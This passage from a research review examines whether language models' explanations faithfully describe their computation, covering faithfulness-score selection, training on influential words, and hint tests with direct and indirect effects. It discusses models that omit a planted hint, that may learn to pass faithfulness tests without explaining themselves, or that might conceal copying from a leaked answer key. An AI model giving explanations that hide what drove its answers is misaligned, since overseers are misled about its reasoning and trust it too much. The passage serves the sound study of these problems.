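The revised explanations were also longer, which gave them more chances to contain the word. Length can't explain all of the improvement, since written self-critique produced the longest explanations but improved the least among the revision methods. Wang and Atanasova acknowledge that they used only one kind of faithfulness test.

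### Selecting by a faithfulness score

In August 2026, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), selected explanations explicitly for their measured faithfulness. They used two measures:

- The first averages three checks. These test whether the explanation contains the answers to questions that the model derives from it, whether the model's answer changes when the explanation argues for another one, and whether the model notices that information is missing after the software removes the keywords it considered important.
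- The second rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and shows it to the model in a new session. The original explanation passes if the model switches to that answer.

The second measure partly tests how easily text in the prompt sways the model. A model that is very easily swayed would pass nearly every time, whatever caused its original answer.

Dhaini and colleagues put the six highest-scoring explanations into a prompt as worked examples and measured how accurately the model answered new questions. Compared with choosing examples at random, this raised average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point with the first measure and 0.9 points with the second. Using the lowest-scoring explanations lowered it by 3.5 and 4.1 points.

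These averages combine very different results. The first measure's gain depends on one of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, in which Llama-3.3-70B improved by 35 points on school mathematics. Without that combination, the average effect is slightly negative. With the second measure, choosing low-scoring explanations reduced accuracy mainly in mathematics. On the other five datasets, choosing the lowest-scoring explanations improved accuracy by about 2.8 points on average, compared with 1.1 points for the highest-scoring ones.

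Even a large and consistent gain wouldn't show that selection had found faithful explanations, because an explanation can be a good worked example without describing the computation of the model that wrote it. Explanations from a separate model were usually more helpful than the model's own, although they had no connection to its computation.

The worked examples also came from questions the model had originally got wrong, and the researchers had it write new explanations for the correct answers. These are suitable for teaching by example, but they no longer explain the model's own decisions. Using its original explanations of its wrong answers, which were closer to its actual behaviour, gave lower accuracy on average.

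The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. By design, only the top quarter pass the first measure, so some of this disagreement may come from the researchers' choice of cutoff. Still, explanations selected by one measure won't necessarily pass the other.

### Training on the word that matters most

Doi and colleagues used a measurement of the model's behaviour to create training examples. For each input x, they blanked out one word w at a time and measured how far the probability of the model's own answer ŷ fell:

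influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

The word with the largest influence became the target explanation. This method selects from every word in the input, using an experiment on the model to choose. Doi and colleagues call the resulting explanations "pseudo-faithful" because they are more likely to pass the test but may not give the whole cause.

They trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, in three styles of explanation. The model could name the most important word, blank it out of the sentence, or replace it so that the answer would change. In each case, they edited the input as the explanation implied and checked whether the answer changed. These are the results for the larger model on classifying the sentiment of social media posts, with greedy decoding.

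| Style | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank out the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of two models, three tasks and three styles, and fell in the other three. Training on the correct classifications instead improved faithfulness little or not at all, so the improvement didn't come simply from more practice at the task.

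The low pass rates are partly due to the test. In a sample of the training data, the target words passed only 30.4% of the time for the larger model. With two possible answers, no other single word could do better, because if blanking out any word changes the answer, blanking out the target, which is the most influential word, does too. A score of 25.5% is therefore close to the most that naming one word could achieve, and in many of the remaining failures no single word was decisive.

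The target and the test both depend on how the answer responds to edits, so the model may have learned to pass the test rather than to explain itself. Some of the improvement transferred. A model trained to name words in sentiment posts passed the test 7.2 percentage points more often on sentence implication and 4.4 points more often on news topics. Training in one explanation style also helped with the others, but the two styles that edit the sentence did not transfer well to new tasks.

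Doi and colleagues also looked at which words the trained model chose. For sentiment these were often "not", "hate" and "love", and for news topics "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". They take this as tentative evidence against a fixed trick. These choices rule out a memorised list, but a person who had never seen the model would probably guess similar words. A stronger test would use sentences in which the model relies on an unexpected word, or compare its explanations with another model's predictions of which words it relies on.

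### Which gains carry over to another test?

Selecting explanations by their scores on a test will raise the scores on that test even if the selected explanations are no better, so useful evidence of improvement comes from a different test.

Doi and colleagues found transfer between tasks and styles, which partly meets this standard, although every version still tests whether an edit changes the answer. Wang and Atanasova got their best feedback from attention weights and tested with inserted words, so the two measurements were at least separate. Their gain is promising, subject to the problem of repeated words. Zaman and Srivastava used the same judge to find admissions and to count them. After selection, Dhaini and colleagues measured accuracy, not faithfulness on a third measure. None of these studies planted a hint to test whether explanations improved by another method were more likely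 to mention that the model used it.

Other tests often give different results from the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had not mentioned a hint and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed about 60%. The reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

They measured this contribution more precisely by separating two routes from the hint to the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and reasoning c, and let x′ and c′ be the question with the hint and the reasoning written in response to it. Averaged over questions,

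direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

For example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original question and reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points. Much of the hint's influence then passes through the new reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint.

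With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every dataset. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than disconnected from the model's computation. This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a fabrication. But an overseer who reads the argument for C still doesn't learn that the professor hint prompted it, and would trust the same argument too much on the next question.

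### Is this only consistency?

A broader objection is that these tests measure whether a model's explanations are consistent with its behaviour, not whether they describe the computation behind it. A model could learn that people expect the word "hate" to determine sentiment, name it every time and usually be right, without any access to its own computation. An outside observer with enough examples could write equally successful explanations.

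The objection is strongest against tests that compare one output of the model with another, such as rewriting an explanation and checking whether the model follows it. It is weaker against tests that plant hints. The tester chose the hinted option at random, so a large rise in how often models choose it must be due to the hint, and an explanation that never mentions the hint has left out a known cause. We can be more confident of this for the switched answers as a group than for any one of them, and the test covers only influences that the tester thought to plant.

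Consistency is also useful in itself. If an explanation correctly predicts that the answer will change without a particular word, a user can act on that prediction even if the model guessed. But relying on consistency in cases nobody has tested is risky. A model's explanations might accurately report its reliance on words like "hate" and still omit that it copied an answer from a leaked answer key, because training it to give the first kind of explanation doesn't necessarily teach it to disclose the second.
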